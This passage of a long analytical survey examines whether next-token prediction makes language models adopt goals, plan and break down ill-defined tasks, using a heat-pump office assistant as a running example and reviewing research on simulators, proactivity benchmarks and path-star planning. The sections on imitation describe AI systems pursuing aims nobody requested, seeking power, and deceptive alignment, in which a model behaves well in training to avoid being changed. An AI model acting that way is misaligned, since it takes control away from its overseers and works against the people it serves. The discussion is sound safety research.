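*ProactiveVA* (2025), which describes an assistant for data analysts, gives a common definition of proactivity. A proactive assistant anticipates a user's needs, acts without a command, and aims at the user's current or future goals. The warning about the bridge meets all three conditions, but the emails about electricity don't aim at the user's goals.

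The action alone doesn't always show which case it is. If the manager had told the assistant to do whatever is good for customers, the same emails would serve a subgoal. Telling the assistant to stop wouldn't show which it is either, because it might obey even if it had adopted the goal itself.

### Does log loss reward adopting a goal?

The argument that it doesn't has three premises:

1. Log loss scores each prediction given its context, including any goal that the context already reveals.
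2. What leads people to adopt goals is mostly missing from the record.
3. A model gets no credit for predicting a better goal than the one the person adopted.

Training a model to predict therefore doesn't directly reward it for initiating goals. The obvious objection is that diaries, memoirs and company histories contain thousands of sentences in which people adopt goals, beginning "I decided to", and a model has to predict how they continue.

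The first premise is true by the definition of log loss, but it proves less than it seems to. If a clerk's project takes up 500 entries in a log, one entry might record her decision to start it and the other 499 her work on it. Most of the training on this log is therefore in predicting how she pursues a goal she already has. But the decision entry counts as much as any other, so the model gets some training in predicting when people adopt goals.

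The argument depends more on the second premise. Suppose the invoicing software loses orders in 5% of offices. In 80% of these, a clerk notices the fault and starts a project to check old invoices, but doesn't write down what she noticed. Clerks in other offices never start one. The logs show the project starting without warning in 4% of offices, so the best predictor gives it a probability of 4% in every office. An assistant that starts the project with this probability would do so in only 4% of the offices with the fault, compared with 80% for the clerks, and 95% of the projects it started would be in offices without the fault.

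This assistant adopts goals as often as people do, but without their reasons. It is also prone to self-delusion, in which it treats its own actions as evidence. In the logs, only clerks who had seen a fault began checking invoices, so once the assistant begins checking, it will predict that it is about to find lost orders. If the logs also contained the complaints that alerted the clerks, the model could learn to start the project in the right offices. Whether the assistant lacks people's reasons therefore depends on what the record includes. A firm's email archive may include most of the reasons for its projects, while a person's diary may leave out what made a goal attractive.

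The third premise is about which goal a person should adopt. Suppose a clerk spends an afternoon relabelling folders while customers wait for refunds. A model that predicted she would handle the refunds has a higher log loss than one that predicted the relabelling, even though handling the refunds was the better goal. The objection has some force here too, because people write about which goals they regret. A model that predicts "I should have dealt with the refunds" has learned something about what people consider worthwhile, and a suitable prompt could draw on that knowledge.

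Lowering the temperature, which let chess models play better than the players they learned from, wouldn't help with starting projects. In the invoice example, carrying on as before has a probability of 96%, so at a temperature near zero the assistant would never start the project, even in the offices that need it.

The argument therefore holds if one takes its conclusion literally. Log loss rewards a model for predicting which goals people will adopt in a given situation, and never for adopting a goal because it is worth pursuing. However, an agent induced from the model could still adopt a goal.

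### Picking up a goal from text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gives an account of how a predictor comes to write as if it had a goal. In his model of how text is produced, a person with certain beliefs and desires is drawn from a population, forms an intention, such as warning a customer, and writes something to carry it out. The language model is trained only on what people write, but Andreas claims that it sometimes infers a rough, partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that this representation affects what it writes next.

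If g stands for the writer's possible goals, an ideal predictor calculates

P(next words | text so far) = sum over g of P(g | text so far) × P(next words | g, text so far)

Andreas's scheme draws a writer's desires from a population and doesn't explain where they come from. In goal inference, the predictor spreads its probability over all the goals that fit the text so far. If the harness then samples a sentence that fits only one of them, the predictor continues as a writer with that goal would. For example, an email that begins "Dear customers" could advertise a new product, announce a price rise or give advice on saving electricity. Once the harness has sampled "Many of you heat rooms that nobody uses", the predictor will probably continue with the advice.

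Andreas demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of statements A, another third believe a set B, and the rest believe both, even where the two sets contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles and then had it write new ones. Of the network's articles, 31% were consistent with an author who believed A, 33% were consistent with one who believed B, and the other 36% could only have come from an author who believed both. So the network usually kept to one author's beliefs throughout an article, although it had no beliefs of its own about which set was true.

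Although the network was trained only on prediction, it also represented the type of author internally. A simple classifier using the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. If each statement counts as one token, this is about as accurate as possible, because an author who believes both sets will draw the first five statements from a single set one time in sixteen. When Andreas fixed the network's starting state to the average for articles by A authors, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

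For evidence about goals, Andreas relies on a test by Stephanie Lin and colleagues, made up of questions that people on the internet usually answer wrongly. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith who wanted to be truthful, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. The goal reflected in the answers thus came from the context and changed with the prompt. Andreas also gives stories in which characters act on their beliefs and motives. He generated these with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with further training, so they are weaker evidence about what prediction alone can do.

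In a view influential in AI safety since 2022, a base model is a *simulator* and the writers and characters it produces are *simulacra*. Supporters compare the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a person does but don't have the person's goals. A model can write both sides of an argument between a burglar and a detective, and can just as easily write a scene in which either of them gives up. A character's goal may also disappear when the scene changes. On this view, lower log loss makes the simulation more accurate but doesn't make the characters better at achieving their goals, since many of the people in the training data are bad at achieving theirs.

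The model might still have one goal of its own, to predict accurately. If so, we would expect it to write simple, repetitive text whenever it could, because such text is easier to predict. Supporters of the simulators view reply that training on a fixed record gives it no reason to write this way.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* objects that a model's output can affect the training of its successors. Suppose a model finds an unusually clear way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation in conversations with the model and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training text for the next model. If the next model arrives at the same explanation by the same computation, training will reinforce that computation because it now predicts the text well. Over several generations, training could therefore favour computations that change what people write.

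This qualifies the claim that a predictor never benefits from its effects on the world. The record is fixed while one model is trained, but it can change before the next one is. The pressure is probably weak, because the next model gets the same credit however it predicts the explanation. It also favours whatever people copy, whether or not a model was trying to spread it.

### Leaving agents without a task

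If the simulators view is right, a model without a task should pick up whatever goal its prompt and training make likely. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six commercial models three times each, with no external task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the model's final response in one cycle became a note to itself in the next. The only actions the model could take were storing memories and sending messages to a human operator.

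Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three groups. In seven, the model carried out a project, such as designing a system for managing knowledge. In four, it set up experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it philosophised about its own nature. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by studying ant colonies. It came up with "negative pheromones", which would mark bad routes, turned the idea into an algorithm and wrote a simulation. It could not run the code, so it reasoned through the program instead and found four bugs.

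This is an impressive demonstration of staying with a project, but weak evidence that the models initiate goals. The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and included the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". Adopting a goal was therefore part of following the instructions, so the runs show which goals the models choose when told to choose one.

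Those choices depended heavily on the model. All six runs with GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. Szeider set the temperature between 0 and 0.2, which should make repeated runs more alike, but Grok 4's runs each fell into a different group at a temperature of 0. He suggests that training gave GPT-5 and o3 a strong bias towards completing tasks. All the models had further training after learning to predict text, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. No run included a request for more capabilities or an attempt to continue after the session ended.

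*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models and people choose goals. It calls the ability to define one's own goals *autotelicity*, though players in its experiment choose from a fixed set. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can try to brew any of six potions. Each has a secret recipe of two or four ingredients, and some recipes contain clues to others. After some practice, the player has 144 trials. In each, they choose a potion and then ingredients, and find out whether the ingredients were right. An unannounced test at the end covers all six potions and two new ones. The human players got no extra reward for learning recipes, so they learned them largely out of interest.

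The 175 people gradually learned to brew various potions and differed in which ones they chose. Molinaro and colleagues ran five models 50 times each. Most models either found one recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model varied little. Written reasoning and a prompt telling the model to act like the students in the original study each helped only somewhat.

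A model that keeps brewing the same potion succeeds on every trial, so this habit might come from outcome training rather than prediction. Four of the models were general-purpose with further training. The fifth, Centaur, is more informative about prediction, because its developers had fine-tuned it on psychology experiments to predict how people behave. It didn't fully match people's choices either, but it often needed several attempts to name an available option, so its results may partly reflect trouble with the format.

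### Help that nobody asked for

Benchmarks of proactive assistance test whether a model volunteers help with the user's goals. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) contains 198 conversations in which users gradually reveal details about their situation. The conversations include 624 points where a good assistant would act on a need the user had implied but not stated. For each point, an AI planner wrote the standard for a good reply before seeing any reply, and the models being tested couldn't see that standard.

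In one conversation, a user setting up an event finishes the paperwork and mentions loading the car after work the next day. One model replies that the plan sounds good and wishes the user a safe drive. Another suggests packing the car in reverse order, so that the equipment the user needs first comes out first. The second reply passes because it uses a detail from the conversation to offer something useful after the task is complete.

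| Model | Passes on a need implied by one early detail | Passes on useful help after the task is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | under 20% |
| Best of the 16 models | 72.9% | 37.2% (GPT-5.5) |

Fourteen of the sixteen models passed fewer than 20% of the tests that came after the task was complete. Scores on these tests had a mean correlation of only 0.51 with six standard benchmarks, which correlate strongly with one another. When Harfi and colleagues showed a model the standard, human raters preferred its replies to its usual ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, not counting ties. So the model could give better help than it usually did, just as the predictor can explain how to call a helpline but doesn't call it.

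Either prediction or later training could explain the models' pleasantries. Most people reply with a pleasantry when someone says a job is finished, so a pleasantry is a good prediction. But Harfi and colleagues tested chat models that had received further training, which may have taught them the same habit. The test also doesn't measure whether models adopt new goals, because a reply passes only if it serves what the user is already doing.

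*Beyond Reactivity* (2025) presents a larger search problem. Its benchmark, PROBE, contains 1,000 cases in which an agent has to search a user's documents, identify an obstacle the user hasn't mentioned, such as a missed deadline, and choose an action to deal with it. Finding the obstacle takes initiative, but the user's commitments determine what counts as an obstacle.

A model can also infer a need that doesn't exist. *ProAgentBench* (2026) describes a person who has several browser tabs open and doesn't need help. A model classified this case correctly when it answered immediately. When it reasoned in writing first, it wrote that the person's activity was unclear, then that so many tabs might cause information overload, and concluded that the person probably needed help. If the office assistant acted on such a conclusion, it would be pursuing a goal it had wrongly attributed to the manager.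 An observer could easily mistake this for goal initiation.

### A key with no door

An agent may also have picked up a goal if it is drawn to something useless for its assigned task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a further-trained model, in fully visible mazes. The prompt told it to reach a goal square, so the experiment tested how the model pursued a goal it was given.

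In one maze, a locked door blocked the way, and the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% in the same maze without a key, but with only 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be due to chance.

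Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games because of its training. If so, a habit learned in training would be interfering with the goal in the prompt. But the prompt also explained what keys and doors do, which may have been enough to suggest fetching the key. The model made few mistakes when the door was missing, so the 75% figure applies to only a small share of its moves.

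Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, which it did with an accuracy of about 70% per square. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's apparent departures from its goal may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the maze. This evidence is correlational, however, and when the researchers altered the model's activity one layer at a time, its moves didn't change, so they couldn't confirm that it was using this representation to choose them.

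Outside such experiments, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that had pursued aims nobody had requested.

### Could an imitator become a dangerous planner?

On the simulators view, a predictor's training gives it no goals of its own. David Krueger, an AI researcher, questioned this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that is biased toward simple explanations and learns to predict those decisions well should learn something close to a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. In Krueger's example, an AI imitates a person who plans only a limited time ahead, but it learns to plan without that limit. It might then seek power or resources, because they are useful for almost any long-term aim.

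Suppose the firm's stock clerk orders a month's worth of parts at a time, and the storeroom holds exactly a month's supply. A model could predict his orders using the rule "order enough for a month" or the rule "order as much as will fit". Both rules give the same log loss on every order in the record. If the firm moves to a large warehouse, a model that orders by the second rule will fill it with parts.

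Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He noted that small errors in imitation might be harmless, and that developers could choose types of model less likely to learn planning. He also pointed out that people may act on context the imitator lacks, in which case the imitator may learn something quite different from their planning.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An AI that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator will probably imitate humans well.

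They restate Krueger's argument as the worry that a model may learn "achieve X optimally" because it is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that a model has to account for all its training data. People never carry out optimal plans that involve taking over the world to make sure they succeed, so a model that predicted such plans would be inaccurate. A model that predicted human planning in most situations and optimal planning in a few would be needlessly complicated.

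This reply is convincing where the record distinguishes between the two kinds of planner. Suppose the idea of human planning makes each entry 1% more probable than its rival does. After 1,000 entries, the odds have shifted in its favour by a factor of about 21,000. But if both ideas give every entry the same probability, as with the record of the small storeroom, the odds don't shift. A model trained on the records of many firms would also see clerks with large warehouses who don't fill them, and could reject the second rule.

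Cohen and Hutter's restatement is also more extreme than Krueger's original, in which the planner doesn't have to be optimal and might only look somewhat further ahead than people do. Such a planner would be harder to distinguish from a person, but the smaller the error, the less reason there is to expect a catastrophe. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether an error could be too small for the training data to reveal and still large enough to be dangerous in use.

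Yudkowsky has made the related argument that anything able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator needs some such ability but deny that this gives it a goal. A planning procedure needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects as inputs. An imitator might use such a procedure to predict which emails a manufacturer would send to get computers built. This produces a plan inside the imitator, and no computers exist until somebody sends the emails. In the heat pump firm's office, the harness does send the assistant's emails, but they are the emails the assistant predicts a person would write, regardless of any other plans it calculated while making the prediction.

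A planner might escape correction if it behaved like a person throughout training and pursued its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter adapt this possibility from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being changed. The first of their two replies is that such a planner would have to believe that it is part of a computer on Earth and that its choices will matter after the next adjustment to the model. A component that only helps make a prediction has no use for these beliefs.

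Cohen and Hutter's second reply is that training would gradually remove the hidden planner. During training, the planner would only approve the human-like answer that another part of the network had already worked out, and a component that always approved would do this equally well. Because training adjusts the network to improve its predictions, it would tend to repurpose the planner's parameters for that. Cohen and Hutter concede that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. It is harder to apply if the planner shares parameters with the part that imitates people.

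They also consider an imitator that believes it is writing a story about a superintelligent AI. They answer that it would write what a human author would, and no human author knows a plan for taking over the world that would work. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a predictor can outperform all of its sources, as some of the chess models did, though outperforming them at chess is far less than devising a plan for world domination.

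The basic argument also assumes that an imitator that predicts people well in training will still resemble them in use. An induced agent creates situations that no one in the record faced, and Christiano's block-stacking robot shows that even the best available imitation can differ greatly from what the person does. But an imitator that fails to match people is much more likely to be incompetent than to conspire successfully, so these problems weaken the claim that imitators are useful more than the claim that they won't cause extinction.

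Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not rule out lesser harms. The record includes fraudsters, and an assistant that accurately imitates one will commit fraud. Andreas warns that prompts can make a model simulate people with malign intentions. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion also applies only to systems that learn by imitation. They do see an existential risk in reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible. If the firm began rewarding its assistant for every customer whose electricity bill fell, their argument would no longer apply to it.

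## Breaking down ill-defined tasks

Someone who has a goal may still not know how to pursue it. Suppose the owner of the heat pump firm tells the office assistant to "find out why sales fell". The owner has supplied a goal, but she hasn't specified what would count as an answer, where to look or how long to spend. This is an *ill-defined task*, meaning that whoever does it has to work out its success criterion, parts or limits. Dividing a task into parts whose completion completes the whole is called *decomposition*.

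### Why sales fell

The assistant has to decide what the owner means. She may mean that sales fell compared with last year or with her forecast. Even if it is true, "the winter was mild" won't help her if she wants a cause she can do something about, though it may be enough if she needs an explanation for the bank.

The assistant also has to choose which questions to ask. It could start from the identity

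sales = enquiries × share of enquiries that become orders × average price

Suppose the firm had 400 enquiries both last year and this year, and the average order was £8,000 in both. Last year 25% of enquiries became orders, so sales were £800,000. This year only 20% did, so sales were £640,000. The whole fall comes from the smaller share of enquiries that became orders, so the assistant can drop the question of advertising and study what happens between an enquiry and an order. Dividing sales by town would have been just as correct, but it wouldn't have helped find the cause if sales had fallen by 20% in every town.

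Then the assistant has to decide when to stop. Suppose it finds that quotes now take three weeks instead of one because an estimator left. It could report this immediately, check whether the customers who waited longest were the ones who went elsewhere, or find out why the estimator left. The owner's request doesn't settle which it should do.

### Work that never reaches the report

People record few of these decisions in their finished reports. An analyst might begin her report with "Sales fell by 20% because quotes now take three weeks" and continue with the evidence. She would probably leave out the division by town, the afternoon she spent on weather records and her reasons for stopping. She would also know her conclusion before she wrote the first sentence, like the expert in the box game who never needs to peek. A model trained on such reports learns to open with a cause. If it writes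 a report without doing the analysis, it will pick a cause that is common in such reports and then argue for it.

Clarifying questions are especially easy to leave out of records of work. Suppose a customer complains that a program's export function "loses the dates". The dates may be missing from the file, or they may be in a format that the customer's spreadsheet can't read. If both are equally likely and fixing the wrong one wastes two hours, guessing wastes an average of one hour, while asking takes five minutes. But if the programmer asks by phone, and the archive contains only the complaint and the finished fix, the best predictor of the archive will assign each fix a probability of one half and never output a question.

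Some records do show how people break down ill-defined tasks. Programmers discuss bugs in public threads, including their wrong guesses and requests for details, and some companies publish reviews of their own failures that describe the false leads. This work is therefore likely to be better recorded in software than in trades where people talk through a problem and file only the result.

### A puzzle with one hard step

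A model may learn the most important decision badly even from a complete record. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle, the *path-star task*. Several paths lead out from a central point and never meet. The model receives a shuffled list of all the links between neighbouring points, the centre, and a goal at the end of one path. It must write out the path from the centre to the goal.

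Suppose there are five paths, and the correct one is 7 → 31 → 4 → 58 → 90. The easy way to solve the puzzle is to work backwards. Only one link leads to 90, from 58, only one leads to 58, and so on back to the centre. Working forwards, the solver must choose among five links at the centre, and nothing near the centre indicates which is right. After that choice, each point has only one link leading outwards.

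With teacher forcing, the model has already received 31 when it has to predict 4, so it can find the link that begins with 31 and copy the other end without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his coach.

A model that uses this shortcut and guesses the first step has a log loss of ln 5, or 1.61, on that step and almost zero on the other three. Its average loss is about 0.40, and it predicts 80% of the points correctly during training. But when it has to write the whole path itself, it finds the right one only 20% of the time. Longer paths raise the training accuracy further. If there are two paths with 19 points each after the centre, the same strategy predicts 97% of the points correctly and still takes the wrong path half the time.

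Even with a low average loss, the model could still improve by learning to choose the first step, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the shortcut removes the help it would need. The model could have learned from the later points to trace the path backwards one link at a time, but once the shortcut predicts those points, it learns nothing more from them. It then has to learn the first step from its loss on that step alone, which requires three backward lookups in a row. Getting only two of the lookups right predicts the first step no better than guessing. If the model had ten candidate operations for each lookup, only one combination in a thousand would work, and training would provide no signal that a combination was nearly right. The list of hashes presented a similar difficulty.

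They trained three models on 200,000 of these puzzles. GPT-Mini is a small transformer and Mamba has a different architecture, and both started from scratch. GPT-2 large had already learned to predict text. With five paths of the length in the example, the results were:

| Model | Finds the path after ordinary training | Follows a random first step to the end | Finds the path after training without the true earlier steps | Writes the path correctly in reverse |
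|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Mini | 19.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-2 large | 19.4% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| Mamba | 20.2% | 99.5% | 0% | 99.1% |

The second column of results confirms that the models learned the shortcut. When the experimenters chose a first step at random, the models followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. For the third column, the experimenters replaced the true earlier points with a meaningless symbol during training. GPT-2 large then learned the task, learning the later points before the earlier ones, which suggests it was working backwards. The other two models couldn't learn even their training puzzles this way. All three succeeded when trained on paths written from the goal to the centre, so the puzzle itself wasn't too hard for them.

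In a further test, GPT-2 large, trained to predict only the first step, was right 18.9% of the time. The shortcut therefore seems to stop the later steps from making the first step easier, without making the first step itself harder.

A model that learns from analysts' reports may have a similar problem. Once the word "quotes" appears in the opening sentence, much of the report is predictable, so the model can learn to write a coherent analysis of slow quotes without learning when to suspect them. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same happens with stories. If a traitor turns out to have been a double agent, the author must have planned this before writing the betrayal, but a model can predict the revelation after reading the betrayal. They did not test this and say they don't know whether the failure occurs in ordinary text. It may be milder there. The puzzle has no partial hints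 about the first step, while a sales report usually follows emails or figures that make some causes more likely than others, so a model can improve its first choice gradually.

### Smaller versions of the same puzzle

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes that next-token prediction is at fault. Frydenlund's earlier paper, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models*, reported that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in some settings. The later paper extends this result to the left-to-right transformers that chatbots use, and finds several small training changes that make the task learnable.

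One of these changes is to place the goal anywhere along a path instead of always at the end. Some training puzzles then have a goal only one or two links from the centre. A model can learn to solve these with a single lookup and then add more lookups for more distant goals. Mixing paths of different lengths also works. Both changes leave the shortcut available, so it doesn't need to be prevented. Frydenlund concludes that the models need training examples that break the task into parts, and that the original puzzle is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself.

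Two other experiments complicate the idea that the puzzle tests planning. In one, models had to name the first step and the end of every path before writing out the correct path. They learned which points were first steps and which were ends, but not which first step belonged to which end, and solved the puzzle in only 4 of 80 trials. Frydenlund takes this as evidence that the hard part is reconstructing a path rather than choosing one. In the other experiment, Frydenlund listed each path's links in order, though still mixed with links from other paths, and models learned the task on small graphs without any other help. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from reading a shuffled list in one direction.

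All of these remedies stopped working as the paths became longer or more numerous. Moving the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials under conditions like those of the original experiment, which used a fixed set of training puzzles instead of generating new ones continually. Still, Frydenlund has refuted the claim that next-token prediction can't learn this task at all.

For ill-defined tasks, the question therefore becomes whether the record includes easier versions of the hard decisions. In the puzzle, a researcher who knew the solution supplied them. An archive of business reports may contain some by accident. For example, a report that a shop sold nothing on Tuesday because it was closed gives the solution to a very small version of the owner's problem. But an archive that kept only the conclusions of long investigations would resemble the original puzzle.

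### Predicting more than the next step

Another remedy is to change what the model has to predict. In *multi-token prediction*, it predicts several future tokens at once from the same earlier text. With k tokens, the loss at each point is

loss = −[log P(next token) + log P(token after next) + … + log P(k-th token ahead)] / k

At the centre of the example, the model now has to predict 4 as well as 31 before it is given 31, so copying the other end of a link is no longer enough. The prediction objective is still static, but it rewards looking further ahead.

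Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared this method with ordinary training on puzzles with two paths. Predicting one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, although the model still wrote one token at a time when tested. They also studied a simplified two-layer model trained on very short paths, where the extra token is the goal. They proved that predicting the goal teaches the first layer to pick it out, after which the second layer can learn to find the point that leads to it.

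To check whether the benefit comes only from blocking the shortcut, Huang and colleagues built a puzzle in which the path branches at every step, so that knowing one point never determines the next. Ordinary training did better on this puzzle than on the original and improved with more data, but multi-token prediction was still ahead in most settings, especially with little data or a small model. The team then tried two problems in which a solver needs the whole solution before writing the first token. In *3-SAT*, which requires making each variable in a logical formula true or false so that the whole formula holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with ordinary training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. In *Countdown*, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

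*Next-latent prediction* trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), models trained this way solved close to 100% of path-star puzzles, even with seven paths. On Countdown, they reached 58.7%, compared with 57.3% for multi-token prediction and 33.1% for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues' ordinarily trained models scored almost twice that 33.1% on Countdown, so the size of the benefit evidently depends on experimental details.

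Teoh and colleagues also examined how models fail at Countdown. To make 24 from 90, 8, 20 and 50, one can write 90 × 8 = 720, then 50 − 20 = 30, then 720 ÷ 30 = 24. Models without a plan usually got the early equations right and made most of their errors in the last one. They had used up their numbers on steps that didn't lead to the target, so they wrote a false equation that ended in it. Similarly, an assistant answering the owner's question might analyse the firm's figures correctly for several pages, find that they don't explain the fall, and then attribute the fall to them anyway because the report needs a conclusion.

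The benefits nearly disappeared when Teoh and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on web text. The best version averaged 59.21% on standard tests, against 58.82% for ordinary training, and was slightly worse at predicting the next token, by about 0.03 nats. Most of these tests are multiple-choice, so they may not detect better planning. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, uses multi-token prediction, according to Huang and colleagues, so developers evidently find it worthwhile. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cautions that a model trained this way may perform better and still rely on shortcuts that ignore the rules of its environment.

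### Planning before writing anything

Most experiments with path-star used models far smaller than today's. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how many steps larger models can learn to plan without writing any down. A model had to name only the first step of the path, and each training run used paths of a single length, so the model had no easier puzzles to learn from.

| Model | Longest path at which it beat guessing |
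|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in its prompt | 7 steps |

The paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's five-path puzzle have four steps, so their small models failed where this table would suggest. GPT-4o is vastly larger but gained only two steps. The measure is also generous, because a model passed if it did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. But the figure for GPT-5.4 may understate what it could learn, since OpenAI doesn't let customers fine-tune it and the experimenters turned off its written reasoning.

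Xu and colleagues found that learning a strategy was harder than using one. Models trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing, but models that learned a strategy from shorter paths could apply it to paths of up to eight steps. This agrees with Frydenlund's account. So does an earlier result that Xu and colleagues cite, in which small models trained on easy and hard searches together planned at least 15 steps ahead.

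Writing the steps down removed the limit, at least up to the longest paths Xu and colleagues tried. When the training examples included the backward search in words, models solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 weight updates. Xu and colleagues see this as encouraging for people who monitor AI systems by reading their reasoning, because a model that has to write out its plan can't easily hide it. The result also suggests that models would learn to break down ill-defined tasks much more easily from records in which people wrote out how they divided the problem. Current models also learn to write out such reasoning through outcome training.

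### Rhymes and brackets

Other researchers have found plans inside language models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it wrote the second line, its representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active. By default, it ended the line with "rabbit", but when the experimenters suppressed that representation, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

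Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A model is planning for a later word if it has an internal representation of that word before writing it, and if suppressing the representation changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the text. They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. Gemma also completed the couplet with a rhyme, "habit", but they found no sign that it had chosen the word in advance, so it seems to have chosen it only on reaching the end of the line.

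The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A representation of the 1 was already active eight tokens before the model wrote it, when the model was about to write a comma. When the experimenters suppressed this representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The experimenters drew their examples from 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma could solve, and found that it switched between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

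The base model planned too, but less effectively. It solved the tasks that needed only improvisation and did worse on those that involved planning. Instruction tuning apparently improved an ability the base model already had. This is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce some planning, though the plans in these examples extend over only a few words or a line of code.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) studied planning statistically instead of word by word. They compressed a model's internal states into a small set of codes and calculated the mutual information between the states before an answer and those during it. In path-finding, the states carried information about tokens well beyond the next one, while in tasks that required only local grammar, the information was concentrated on the next token. The states also retained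 information about correct answers that the model didn't go on to give. Multi-token prediction made models only modestly less short-sighted. The researchers use these measurements only for comparisons and don't claim that mutual information measures planning directly.

So a model can learn from prediction to choose a word to prepare for a later one, and this might help with choosing "quotes" in the first sentence of a report. But the rhyme, the program and the puzzle all have a clear standard of success, so none of these studies tests whether a model can work out what the standard should be.

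### Commissioned work

Paid projects come closer to the owner's request. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collected 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, product design and data analysis, which had taken professionals an average of 28.9 hours. An AI agent received the brief and the necessary files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Developers have since released much stronger models, so this result doesn't describe today's agents.

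The projects were also better defined than much real work. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that each brief contained enough information to complete the project, and they excluded projects that required talking to anyone. Scores therefore didn't depend on whether, or how well, an agent asked questions. The owner's request would have needed a longer brief to qualify for the index, and whoever wrote that brief would have done part of the work.

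Even so, nobody could fully write down the standard of success. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work, particularly in design, could satisfy every item and still fall short of what a professional would deliver. They switched to an overall judgement, and their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. People can evidently share a standard that they can't spell out. An agent that works only from the brief has to supply this standard itself.

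A low score doesn't show whether an agent chose a bad plan or carried out a good one badly. The path-star experiments separate these failures unusually well. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models could follow any path almost perfectly but couldn't choose the right one. Qwen 2.5-7B, one of the models Xu and colleagues tested, had the opposite problem on paths longer than those it had trained on. In 95% of its errors, it named a point on the correct path, but not the first one, because it had started working backwards from the goal and stopped too soon.

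Giving an agent a professional's plan for a paid project could show whether it struggles more with breaking down the project or with doing the parts. If the agent completes 3 projects out of 100 by itself and 40 with such a plan, its main weakness is decomposition. If the plan raises the number only to 5, the agent mostly lacks the skill to do the parts. The plan would have to be fairly general, because a sufficiently detailed one would include the work itself. One could also test the agent's plans by having professionals carry them out.

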